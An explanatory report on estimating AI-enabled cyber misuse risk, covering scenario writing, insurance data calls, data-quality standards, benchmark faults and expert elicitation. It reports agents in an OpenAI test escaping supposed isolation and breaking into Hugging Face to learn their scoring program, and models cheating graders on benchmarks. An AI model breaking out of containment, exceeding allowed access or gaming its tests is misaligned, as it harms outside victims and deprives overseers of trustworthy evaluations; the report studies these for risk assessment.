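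An analyst who relies on history estimates an event's annual rate by dividing the number of past occurrences by the number of years. If the event has not happened in ten years, the estimate is zero. The usual formula for the variance of this estimate divides the estimated rate by the number of years, so it also gives zero, and the estimate looks certain. Yet an event that happens once in 50 years on average has an 82% chance of not happening in a ten-year period.

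The alternative estimator adds imagined events to observed ones. Suppose past incidents support an estimate of $30 million a year in losses from ordinary ransomware attacks on small firms. A team then imagines criminals tampering with an update to popular backup software, causing thousands of firms to lose their files on the same morning. If specialists expect this once in 50 years at a cost of $1 billion, it adds $20 million a year and brings the total to $50 million. Carpenter and colleagues also allow for an analyst who doesn't speculate formally but still notices some imagined risks. An analyst who accounts for a quarter of the backup software risk would include $5 million of the $20 million and underestimate the annual total by $15 million.

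That shortfall is measured against an estimate that includes imagined events and may itself be wrong. If criminals would tamper with the update only once in 1,000 years, the true addition is $1 million. The analyst who used only history is then wrong by $1 million, while the one who included the imagined event is wrong by $19 million. Adding imagined events therefore improves the total only if analysts can estimate their expected losses reasonably well. The paper assumes that errors in the loss estimates average out to zero, but a critic of frightening stories would dispute that.

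The addition can go wrong in other ways. If two stories describe the same event under different names, adding them counts it twice. One newly discovered flaw can set off a series of attacks, which breaks the assumption of independence. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model can be modified. They also note that people who speculate may become overconfident and underestimate what they have not yet imagined.

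### Why different people should write and price the scenarios

People who have spent weeks making a catastrophe believable are badly placed to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want the scenario writers to be independent of the underwriters, the insurance specialists who estimate probabilities and losses. Sceptical underwriters can then give a dramatic story a very low probability before a regulator bans something because of it.

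In the mathematical version, this approach works if the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined catastrophe grows. The model assumes this without explaining why, and the opposite is at least as plausible because underwriters have the least experience with the largest events. Independent underwriters don't share the writers' attachment to the scenario, but they still lack knowledge of such events.

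The American terrorism insurance programme, the source of the radioactive car bomb scenario in Atlanta, already separates part of this work. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes its history. Congress created the programme after the 11 September 2001 attacks. It requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. Since 2016, an office in the Treasury has run a yearly "data call" in which insurers report on their business and, in recent years, estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. An outside organisation collects the answers and passes only anonymous totals to the Treasury.

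In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into a group of data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury specifies the crash coordinates and the kinds of buildings hit. Insurers then calculate the total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In one case involving nuclear power plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion.

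The essay proposes a similar exercise for AI. It argues that existing war games about AI rarely produce systematic estimates of loss, while insurers have the staff, computers and routines to make them. The government can also compel a whole industry to take part. More than 700 insurers may have answered in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market. The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

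The paper takes seriously the objection that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others, whereas a data call describes one limited event. It replies that a large cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already estimate, whether or not AI was involved, and that people in 2001 thought terrorism was uninsurable too. The first reply is convincing as far as losses go, because a week without cloud services costs a hospital the same whoever caused it.

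In the data call's scenario, as the essay describes it, insurers estimate how much an attack would cost and who would pay, but not how likely it is. Eleven data calls are therefore good evidence that insurers can price a hypothetical loss, but not that they can estimate how often it would occur. This also weakens the essay's claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because an estimate of $240 billion in losses does not make an attack seem less likely. Insurers' figures may also leave out uninsured losses, which matters if the victims are small firms.

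The developer can separate these roles in the same way on a smaller scale. Its security researchers could write the scenarios, outside insurance analysts could estimate the losses, and a panel of cyber specialists who had no part in the writing could estimate the frequencies.

### Whether more detail improves the estimate

Adding a detail to a scenario never makes it more likely. If a scenario has five details and each has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of the whole scenario is about 3%. People often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked a second group how likely a Soviet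 invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension was. The second group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion was only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

Detailed scenarios can lead to the same mistake. "Criminals cut off a city's water" may sound remote, while a version with a named software product, a dismissed engineer and a holiday weekend sounds like it could happen tomorrow. In the model of Carpenter and colleagues, richer stories make loss estimates less noisy, but extra detail cannot raise a probability estimate, so the model cannot be used to judge whether detail does more good than harm.

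Detail probably helps in estimating the size of a loss, as the street and the wind direction did in the Atlanta scenario, but it is mostly a distraction in estimating frequency. A useful frequency estimate covers every comparable attack in every comparable city, not just a car bomb on that particular corner. Detail can still remind specialists of a route they had forgotten, but they should then add that route to the general estimate instead of treating it as the only one.

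The developer can reduce the problem by changing the order of the questions. The specialists first see a plain description of the whole class, such as "any attack that locks the files of at least 1,000 small firms within a week", and estimate how often it will happen. The insurance team then receives the full story and estimates the loss. If anyone later gives the detailed story a higher probability than the class it belongs to, at least one of the figures is wrong.

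### Checking the set against a real attack

A team can check its coverage by taking an incident that happened after it finished its list and looking for the incident's place in the grid. SaferAI's list dates from December 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human attacker directed them. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. METR's independent investigation, also published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents apparently attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

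The grid does not cover this case. Its first dimension is the type of human attacker, from hobbyist to state, and the agents were none of these. Zhang's six attributes do not cover it either, because they also describe human attackers. The decision to leave out intent is also unjustified, because no human attacker on the scale would break into a company to learn how a test is scored.

SaferAI's study set out to cover misuse, and an attack that no person intended is not misuse. The EU's code of practice would class it as loss of control. RAND had already run war games about losing control of AI, so the general idea was not beyond imagining. What a team fails to imagine depends partly on which other teams it talks to. If a developer has one group for misuse and another for loss of control, both groups could easily miss a scenario like this, even though the stolen data or broken service would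 look the same to the victim.

A team might have found this scenario by working backwards from the outcome. If the team begins with "our model breaks into another company's systems" and asks who could have started the attack, one possible answer is "nobody outside our own testing team". That answer would fit in the grid, beside criminals and states, if the first dimension were the source of the attack instead of the attacker.

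For the cyber model, the change affects "not yet", the option that looked safest. The developer would continue testing the model after choosing it, and the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, so theft by attackers would not be the only remaining risk. The scenario set therefore needs at least one story in which the developer withholds the model and an outside company still suffers a break-in.

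## Checking the quality of the data

The developer now needs figures for its scenarios, such as how many ransomware attacks small firms suffer and how much the model would help the attackers. These figures come from incident records, benchmark scores, trials with human users and expert estimates. Each source has typical faults, which careful calculation does not remove. Banks and insurers have dealt with the same problem for longer, and an AI developer can borrow their standards.

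### What the standards require

During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not work out quickly how much they stood to lose or where their losses were concentrated. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, responded with a set of principles. The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) includes these requirements:

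- **Accuracy.** Controls on risk data should be as strong as those on a bank's accounts. The bank should check the data against their sources and keep a dictionary so that every department uses a term in the same way.
- **Completeness.** The data should cover every material risk. An omission is material if it could change a decision.
- **Timeliness.** The bank should produce up-to-date figures as fast as the risk can change, and faster in a crisis.

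Checking data against its sources requires tracing each figure to its origin, but the Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data include no separate principle for this. The Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) calls such tracing data lineage and reports that banks still find it difficult, although the largest were supposed to comply with the principles by January 2016.

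*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (European Commission, 2015), part of the European Union's Solvency II insurance rules, requires insurers to use complete, accurate and appropriate data when they calculate how much money to set aside for future claims. Complete data go back far enough to show trends, and the insurer must justify leaving out anything relevant. Accurate data contain no material errors and are consistent from one period to the next. Appropriate data suit the purpose and reflect the risks the insurer faces. For example, an accurate record of burglaries is not appropriate for pricing flood insurance. An insurer that uses outside data must also know where they came from and how they were processed.

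The international standard for data used in machine learning, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), is much broader. It lists 23 characteristics, some of which, such as portability, concern computer systems more than risk. Its most useful addition here is the idea of a target population, the population that analysts want to draw conclusions about, which may differ from the one they have data on.

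For the cyber model, the three standards reduce to six questions:

1. **Origin:** Who first recorded the figure, and how?
2. **Accuracy:** Has anyone checked a sample for errors?
3. **Completeness:** What is missing, and could it change the decision?
4. **Consistency:** Did the definition or the method change along the way?
5. **Age:** What has changed since the period the data describe?
6. **Fit:** Do the people, systems and attacks in the data resemble those in the scenario?

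When an answer reveals a fault in the data, the analysts should also record whether the fault makes the risk look too high or too low. The chief executive can't tell from a list of limitations alone whether the estimate is cautious.

### Incident records

Records of past attacks are the natural starting point for estimating baseline risk. Murray and colleagues set their baselines using reports on what attackers do, historical case studies and expert review.

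Incident records miss many ransomware attacks. A firm that pays a ransom quietly may avoid lawsuits, fines and worried customers, and a small firm may not know whom to tell. Attackers have even less reason to be honest. Ransomware groups often publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so a count from their websites leaves out the victims who paid and may include some the group invented.

Suppose the true baseline is the one used earlier: 40 successful attacks a year at $200,000 each, for a loss of $8 million. If only one victim in four reports the attack, the records contain ten attacks and a loss of $2 million. This underreporting can make the estimated uplift too low or too high, depending on how the developer uses the recorded figure. In the earlier example, wide release multiplied the baseline loss by 3.75, to $30 million. If the developer applies that multiplier to the recorded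 $2 million, it gets $7.5 million, an increase of $5.5 million instead of the true $22 million and barely above the $5 million limit for wide release. If it instead estimates the $30 million directly and subtracts the recorded $2 million, it gets an increase of $28 million.

Expensive attacks are also more likely to be reported, because a large company cannot easily hide a week's closure. This makes the average recorded loss per attack too high. The error may offset part of the undercount, but not necessarily all of it.

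Failed attacks are even harder to count. When a filter deletes a malicious email, nobody has much reason to report it. Because of this gap, combining figures from two reasonable sources can produce a worse estimate than taking them all from one bad source. Suppose criminals make 4,000 attempts and 40 succeed, but the records contain all 40 successes and only 400 of the attempts. The chance of success looks like 10% instead of 1%. If analysts take both the success rate and the number of attempts from these records, the errors cancel out, because 10% of 400 is still 40. If they take the number of attempts from a security company that counts blocked emails instead, they estimate about 400 successes, ten times too many.

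Figures that are two or three years old can mislead because they describe attackers who had weaker AI models and firms with different defences. If attempts grow by 5% a month, a count from two years ago is less than a third of today's. If the police have since broken up the largest group, or most firms have started keeping offline backups, the old figure may be too high. A change in definition can also look like a trend. If an agency starts counting data theft without locked files as ransomware, its total rises even if criminals haven't changed what they do.

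Old records do have one good use, which is estimating baseline risk. Figures from before attackers had useful help from AI come closer to it than this year's do, but the analysts still have to adjust them for everything else that has changed.

### Benchmark scores

Murray and colleagues estimate the factors in their risk models partly from scores on two cyber benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Any fault in a benchmark used this way affects the estimates of how many attackers there are, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

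| Fault | Effect on the score | Effect on the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The grading program rejects correct answers | Too low | Too low |
| The model saw the answers in training | Too high | Too high for newly discovered flaws; less so for old flaws that firms have not repaired, since a memorised attack still works on them |
| The model tricks the grading program | Too high if the trick counts as a success | Usually too high |
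| The best models solve nearly everything (saturation) | Stuck near the maximum | Too low for every later, better model |

Faulty grading is common enough to affect benchmark results. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark may well be lower. But the flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer would score only about 84% if their tests rejected every correct solution. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. There is no reason to expect this to cancel out the effect of the flawed tests.

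Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar problem in its own mathematics benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) is part of an update that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Neither benchmark tests hacking, so these error rates do not carry over to Cybench or BountyBench. But they show that problems can contain errors even after specialists have written or checked them, so a developer should have someone audit a sample of any benchmark that affects a release decision.

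Even when the test problems are sound, the score depends on how the evaluator counts attempts. METR's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The highest value is roughly 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons doubled every four months. METR did not consider the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

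When a model cheats on a task, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting every cheated attempt as a failure may therefore understate the risk. The developer should run its risk model with both the lowest and the highest capability estimates that the different scoring rules produce. If the attack in the scenario takes a skilled person six hours, even the lowest estimate is high enough to worry about, and the choice of scoring rule may not affect the decision. If the attack takes 40 hours, the scoring rule could change the decision, and the developer should tell the chief executive so before presenting any estimate of loss.

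### Trials with human users

In a trial with human users, the main question is usually how closely the participants and conditions match the scenario. The target population is the attackers in the scenario, who are unlikely to take part. Suppose the developer recruits 40 computing students, gives half of them access to the model, and allows each student one day to break into a practice network. The ransomware group in the earlier scenario, by contrast, had five members, $50,000 and two months.

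The differences bias the result in different directions. One day is much less than two months, so the trial probably understates how often the group would succeed. The lack of staff watching for intruders on the practice network has the opposite effect. The effect of the students' inexperience is less clear. A novice may gain more from the model than a professional who already knows most of what it can teach, but a novice may also be unable to use its best advice.

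Zhang points out that choosing a test, including a human trial, involves assumptions about the attacker that developers often leave unstated. If the developer describes the attacker in advance, as Zhang recommends, readers can compare the participants with that description. This doesn't remove the differences between them, such as those between students and criminals, but it lets readers see them.

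People in the control group may also secretly use AI, which always makes the uplift look too small. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with the model, so the model triples the success rate. If a quarter of the control group uses another AI model that is just as good, 15% of that group will succeed, and the model will appear only to double the success rate. This gets harder to prevent as people use AI for more of their other tasks. Trials also take so long to recruit for, run and publish that the developer may by then be deciding about a more capable model. Small trials are also prone to random error, which needs separate treatment.

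### Expert estimates

Most analysis of AI misuse would fail the Basel Committee's standard. Banks may use expert judgement in place of complete and accurate data only by exception, and they must document it well enough for an independent reviewer to follow. Analysts of AI misuse have almost nothing but expert judgement to use when they assess an attack that has never happened, such as criminals tampering with an update to popular backup software.

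Solvency II suits this situation better. It lets an insurer with insufficient data use approximations if three conditions hold:

- the shortage does not result from the insurer's own poor collection, storage or checking of data;
- outside data cannot fill the gap;
- the insurer cannot practicably adjust the data it has.

Many developers would fail the first condition. Suppose a developer asks a panel of experts how often vetted customers would sell their logins, but has never searched its own account records for logins from unexpected countries. It would be using expert opinion in place of data it could have collected. It should search the records first, then ask the panel about what the records cannot show.

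Murray and colleagues give some idea of how reliable the remaining estimates are. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one of their risk models. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no fixed limit. They also disagreed more about uplift as the benchmark tasks became harder, so they agreed least about the most capable models. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

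When estimating quantities, language models asked to play the part of experts often predicted much less uplift than the human experts did. They also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. Their narrower ranges are useful only if the truth tends to fall inside them, and nobody can yet check that for attacks that have not happened.

Agreement among experts can mislead too. If all nine have read the same security company's annual report, they may all repeat its undercount, and the analysts will be counting one piece of evidence nine times. The analysts should ask each expert what evidence they relied on and record the answer next to the estimate.

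### How one faulty dataset spread

An error in a dataset can spread widely once other organisations build on it, as a recent case from climate economics shows. On 17 April 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* on how changes in temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%* reports the study's main finding, an average income reduction of 19% by 2049.

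The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, used the study's damage function in its long-term climate scenarios. A damage function is a formula that converts changes in the climate into economic losses. Banks and other financial organisations can use the NGFS scenarios in their own risk assessments. The US Congressional Budget Office also cited the study, and Retraction Watch counted 168 citations in all.

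In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques of the study. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economic data for 1995 to 1999 contained errors. Excluding Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss for 2100 from 62% to 23%. Schötz argued that the study had understated its uncertainty. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and similar economies, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated regions.

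The researchers corrected the Uzbek data and changed their methods. The range for losses by mid-century widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, and the probability that losses under different emission paths would diverge by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%, according to the retraction note as reproduced by Legal Insurrection (2025), a partisan blog. *Nature* judged these changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They took responsibility for the error and plan to submit a new version.

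The error was modest for 2050 and very large for 2100, although the two comparisons use different corrections. A user who had checked only the nearer date might have concluded that the Uzbek data hardly mattered. Leaving out one country at a time and checking whether the result changed would have exposed the problem earlier. A developer can run the same test by leaving out one benchmark, incident database or expert at a time.

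The NGFS's response shows why it helps to know where each figure came from (NGFS, 2025). It had posted a warning about the critiques in August, and on the day of the retraction it told users which results depended on the study. The unaffected results included its short-term scenarios and nearly all the results that concern only the shift to a low-carbon economy. A bank that had copied a single total into a spreadsheet without noting its source could not have made that distinction. The NGFS also promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

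The limitations that the NGFS had published with the original scenarios included the damage function's omission of sea-level rise and future adaptation, but they couldn't include an error that nobody had found. Peer review at a leading journal had missed the error too, so data from a respected source still needs to be checked.

The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends that banks use a pool of damage estimates instead of a single study, because each common method leaves out different kinds of harm. This is good advice, provided the estimates come from different data. If five developers estimate cyber risk from the same faulty benchmark, their results may agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction.

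A faulty estimate also doesn't show that the risk is small. The Potsdam researchers retracted their original analysis, but they maintain that losses remain substantial in the revised one, which had not yet passed peer review at the time of the retraction. Likewise, discarding a bad count of ransomware attacks leaves the developer with less evidence about the risk but doesn't make criminals less active.

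### A data record for one input

The developer can keep a short record for every important input. It needs some way to grade the data, and four grades are enough:

- **A:** The data pass all six checks. Use the figure with its measured error.
- **B:** The data have faults of known direction and size. Correct the figure and give a range.
- **C:** The direction or size of some fault is a guess. Give a wide range and test whether the decision changes within it.
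- **D:** The origin is unknown or the data do not fit the scenario. Do not use the figure in a calculation.

Here is an invented record for the baseline number of ransomware attacks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Successful ransomware attacks per year on small firms, if attackers had no useful help from AI |
| Source | Police database; the team keeps an unaltered copy |
| Date | Attacks during 2022; retrieved on 20 January, six weeks before the decision |
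| Coverage | Firms with fewer than 250 employees that reported an attack |
| Recorded value | 10 |
| Known bias | Too low, because a survey suggests that between one victim in two and one in six reports an attack. Changes in crime and defences since 2022 might have halved or doubled the true number. |
| Grade | C, because the effect of changes since 2022 is a guess |
| Range it justifies | 10 to 120, with a best estimate of 40 |
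| Owner and next step | Head of threat research; ask insurers for their claims data by 10 February |

The bottom of the range assumes that half the victims report, which gives 20 attacks, and that the number has since halved. The top assumes that one in six victims reports, which gives 60 attacks, and that the number has since doubled. The best estimate assumes that one in four victims reports and that the number of attacks has not changed overall. The last row of the record follows Solvency II, which requires insurers to document whether and how they will remedy a limitation and who is responsible.

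The top of the range is twelve times the bottom, but the range is still useful for deciding on wide release. At $200,000 per attack, the baseline loss is between $2 million and $24 million a year. If wide release multiplies that loss by 3.75, it adds between $5.5 million and $66 million a year. Even an increase of $5.5 million is above the $5 million limit, so better police data would not make wide release acceptable.

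The result is more sensitive to the multiplier. At the bottom of the range for the number of attacks, wide release would meet the limit if AI multiplied losses by less than 3.5. At the best estimate of 40 attacks, it would meet the limit only if the multiplier were below about 1.6. The developer should therefore spend its remaining weeks on the evidence for the multiplier, which comes from benchmarks, trials and experts, before it pays for a better count of past attacks.

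## Estimating the risk in a misuse scenario

The decision on wide release depends heavily on the assumption that AI multiplies ransomware losses by 3.75, which is an invented figure. In two papers from December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe how to estimate such multipliers from benchmark scores and expert judgement, and apply the method to their nine cyber scenarios. Researchers who study biological weapons risk have even fewer past attacks to work from, but they have run more trials and surveys, which help show how much to trust such estimates.

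### Four factors

Murray and colleagues calculate the loss in a scenario as a product:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The earlier formula combined the first two factors into attempts per year. Separating them helps because AI may attract people who could not have attacked before or let existing criminals work faster, and the evidence for each is different.

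Here is an invented example in which criminals attack large firms with ransomware.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 32% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 | 12% |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$40 million** | **$172.8 million** | **4.32** | **100%** |

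None of the factors even doubles, yet the loss more than quadruples.

The last column uses logarithms to divide the increase among the four factors, because their separate effects don't add up to the total. If AI changed only one factor at a time, the four increases would be $20 million, $20 million, $24 million and $8 million. They add up to $72 million, far less than the actual increase of $132.8 million. Starting from $172.8 million and returning one factor at a time to its old value gives four reductions that add up to $208.8 million, which is far too much. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so shares calculated this way add up to the whole increase. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47 and that of 4.32 is 1.46, so the chance of success accounts for 0.47 ÷ 1.46, or 32%, of the rise. Murray and colleagues get the same shares using Shapley values, a method from game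 theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change.

They also report two partial multipliers. Efficacy uplift is the change in the chance of success, here 1.6. Volume uplift is the change in the number of attempts, here 1,800 ÷ 800, or 2.25. More than half of the rise in this example comes from more attempts rather than a higher chance of success, so limiting how fast one account can work might reduce the loss more than filtering the most advanced requests.

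### The baseline

The "without AI" column describes a situation that no longer exists. Murray and colleagues define it as one in which any AI that attackers have cannot solve even the easiest of their benchmark tasks. Much of the data behind their estimates is two or three years old.

The definition fits the data only roughly, because GPT-4o already solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks in May 2024. If criminals were getting useful help from such models at the time, the baseline is slightly too high and the estimated uplift slightly too low.

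One cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline, and the researchers usually accepted the expert's corrections. Reviewers can approve a finished document too readily, so the researchers tested one of them by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was checking, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests he was not approving estimates carelessly, but the test covered only one reviewer, and an expert who spots a planted error may still miss an honest mistake that he would have made himself.

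### From test scores to attackers

A key risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts use to estimate a factor in a risk model. Murray and colleagues consider expert attack exercises and trials with human users more comprehensive than benchmarks, but they used benchmarks because each exercise or trial applies to only one AI model and soon goes out of date. They examined about two dozen benchmarks and kept two. They rejected the others, often because these consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for grading. Of the two they kept, Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws.

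The researchers ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five that cover the range. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such record, so they combined several rankings by a language model and had an expert check part of the result.

They then asked experts what the factor would be if a given task were the hardest an AI model could solve and attackers had full use of the model. This meant the model would succeed at that task more than nine times in ten and mostly fail at anything harder. The experts also had to consider what else such a model could probably do, since criminals do not need to solve competition puzzles.

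The experts only have to answer the questions once. When a new model comes out, the developer tests it, finds the hardest task it solves and looks up the factors for that task. The questions are also conditional on AI reaching a given level, so nobody has to predict when that will happen.

This approach has two obvious weaknesses. Models don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so a model that solves the fourth task but not the second can't be placed properly on the scale. And neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios depend on, so the experts had to infer a model's skill at writing fraudulent emails from its skill at finding software flaws.

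### Multiplying along the attack

For the chance of success, Murray and colleagues split the attack into steps and ask about each one on the condition that the attacker has completed the step before. As before, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

In the invented example, the three steps might have chances of 40%, 50% and 25%, which gives the 5% in the table. If AI raises the first to 50% and the third to 32% and leaves the second unchanged, the result is 8%. Each later chance must be conditional on completing the earlier steps, because attackers who have completed the first step are more skilled, on average, than those who tried it. An expert who estimates the later chances for all attackers will make them too low.

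Some steps have alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes with chances of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 30% + 20% − (30% × 20%), or 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance is no higher than that of the route the attacker picks. For simplicity, the researchers left out the term that engineers normally add for unknown causes. They acknowledge this omission, which treats any route nobody included as impossible and so lowers every estimate by an unknown amount.

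Each step in the model also either succeeds or fails, whereas a real intruder might get in but leave traces that help the defenders later. The experts had the most trouble with the simplification of steps that an attacker repeats, such as moving from one computer to the next. They had to give a single probability for all the repetitions together, while accounting for the tenth being easier if the first nine worked.

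### Nine experts and one scenario

Formal expert elicitation is meant to keep the most confident person in a group from dominating its conclusions, as they tend to in ordinary meetings. Murray and colleagues used a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first answers alone. The group then compares answers and reasons in an online workshop, which in this study was run by people with strong forecasting records. Each expert then answers again in private, which makes it easier either to change their answer or to keep it.

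For every factor, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. Asking for the limits before combining any numbers makes people consider how they might be wrong. Letting experts state their own confidence means they don't have to come up with a 90% range, which most people make too narrow.

Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. A single scenario had ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 sets of four numbers per round. To save time, the researchers skipped any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. All nine worked on the scenario of ransomware against small firms, and none of the other eight scenarios has had a human panel.

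Nobody knows how the 34 experts who did not take part would have answered. People who give weeks of their time to a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Some of the answers are also odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same figure for all five levels of capability. Because the panel has nine members with equal weights, each of these experts accounts for 11% of the result.

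Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some of the panel had evidently not allowed for the possibility that the others were right. (The others may of course have been wrong.)

### From ranges to a distribution

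A best guess is not enough for the next step, because losses depend on averages and an average can be well above the best guess. Suppose an expert thinks that there will most likely be 300 attackers, but that there could be as few as 150 or as many as 900. The researchers fit such answers to a PERT distribution, a smooth curve between a lower end a and an upper end b with its peak at m. Its mean is

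mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

With limits of 150 and 900, the mean is 375, a quarter above the best guess. In practice, the fitted curve extends a little beyond the expert's limits because the expert is not certain that the true value lies within them. For probabilities, the researchers use a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%.

A computer then combines the factors by Monte Carlo sampling. It picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. After many thousands of repetitions, the results form a distribution of the expected yearly loss.

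Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time avoids the error of averaging each factor separately, which can produce an estimate higher than any expert's. Suppose one expert expects 200 attempts with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 600 attempts by less capable people with a 2% chance. They predict 20 and 12 successful attacks, respectively. Averaging each factor first gives 400 attempts with a 6% chance of success, or 24 successful attacks.

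Sampling also gives a more sensible range than multiplying all the worst cases. Suppose the 90% range for each of the four factors in the ransomware example runs from the estimate divided by 1.5 to the estimate multiplied by 1.5. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the loss would be $875 million, and if all were at the bottom, it would be $34 million. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 90% range of the product is only about $77 million to $389 million. If the errors are related, the true range is wider, as discussed under tail risks.

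The range describes uncertainty about the average annual loss. It doesn't mean that losses will stay below $389 million in 19 years out of 20, since one bad year can be far above the average.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five invented biographies of cybersecurity specialists and asked it to provide estimates and reasons as each specialist. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

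On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the factors are multiplied together. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower. For some levels of AI capability, the humans' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

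The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, which makes little sense because, under the instructions, the more capable model could do everything the weaker one could. They may have judged each task by how relevant it looked to the attack. The human experts were more consistent, but they saw all five tasks side by side and may have felt obliged to give rising estimates.

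Close agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups received the same baseline and a probability can move only a limited distance from it. The substitute failed at estimating quantities, where the evidence leaves the most room for judgement.

### What the nine models show

Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with AI as capable as the best models of October 2025. They rose further when the researchers assumed "saturated" AI, which could reliably solve even the hardest selected tasks. No factor was the largest contributor to the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any. There was no clear difference in how much AI helped beginners and professionals.

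The paired scenarios gave little evidence that AI lets ransomware groups attack larger victims. The number of attackers targeting small firms grew, but the number targeting large firms hardly did. In the infrastructure scenarios, more capable AI drew attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks rose more at small ones.

The largest increase at the October 2025 level was in the scenario where hobbyists send deceptive messages. The result is believable because language models write good emails, but the two benchmarks are least relevant to this scenario. The simulated experts seem to have based the figure on prior knowledge of language models rather than on the test scores.

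In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, estimated losses fell. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that the arithmetic also contributed. For example, if the baseline loss per attack is most likely $1 million, with a range from $0.2 million to $6 million, the PERT formula gives a mean of $1.7 million. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $1.1 million but narrows the range to between $0.8 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to about $1.12 million. The estimated loss falls by about a third even though the expert thinks AI makes the attack 10% more damaging.

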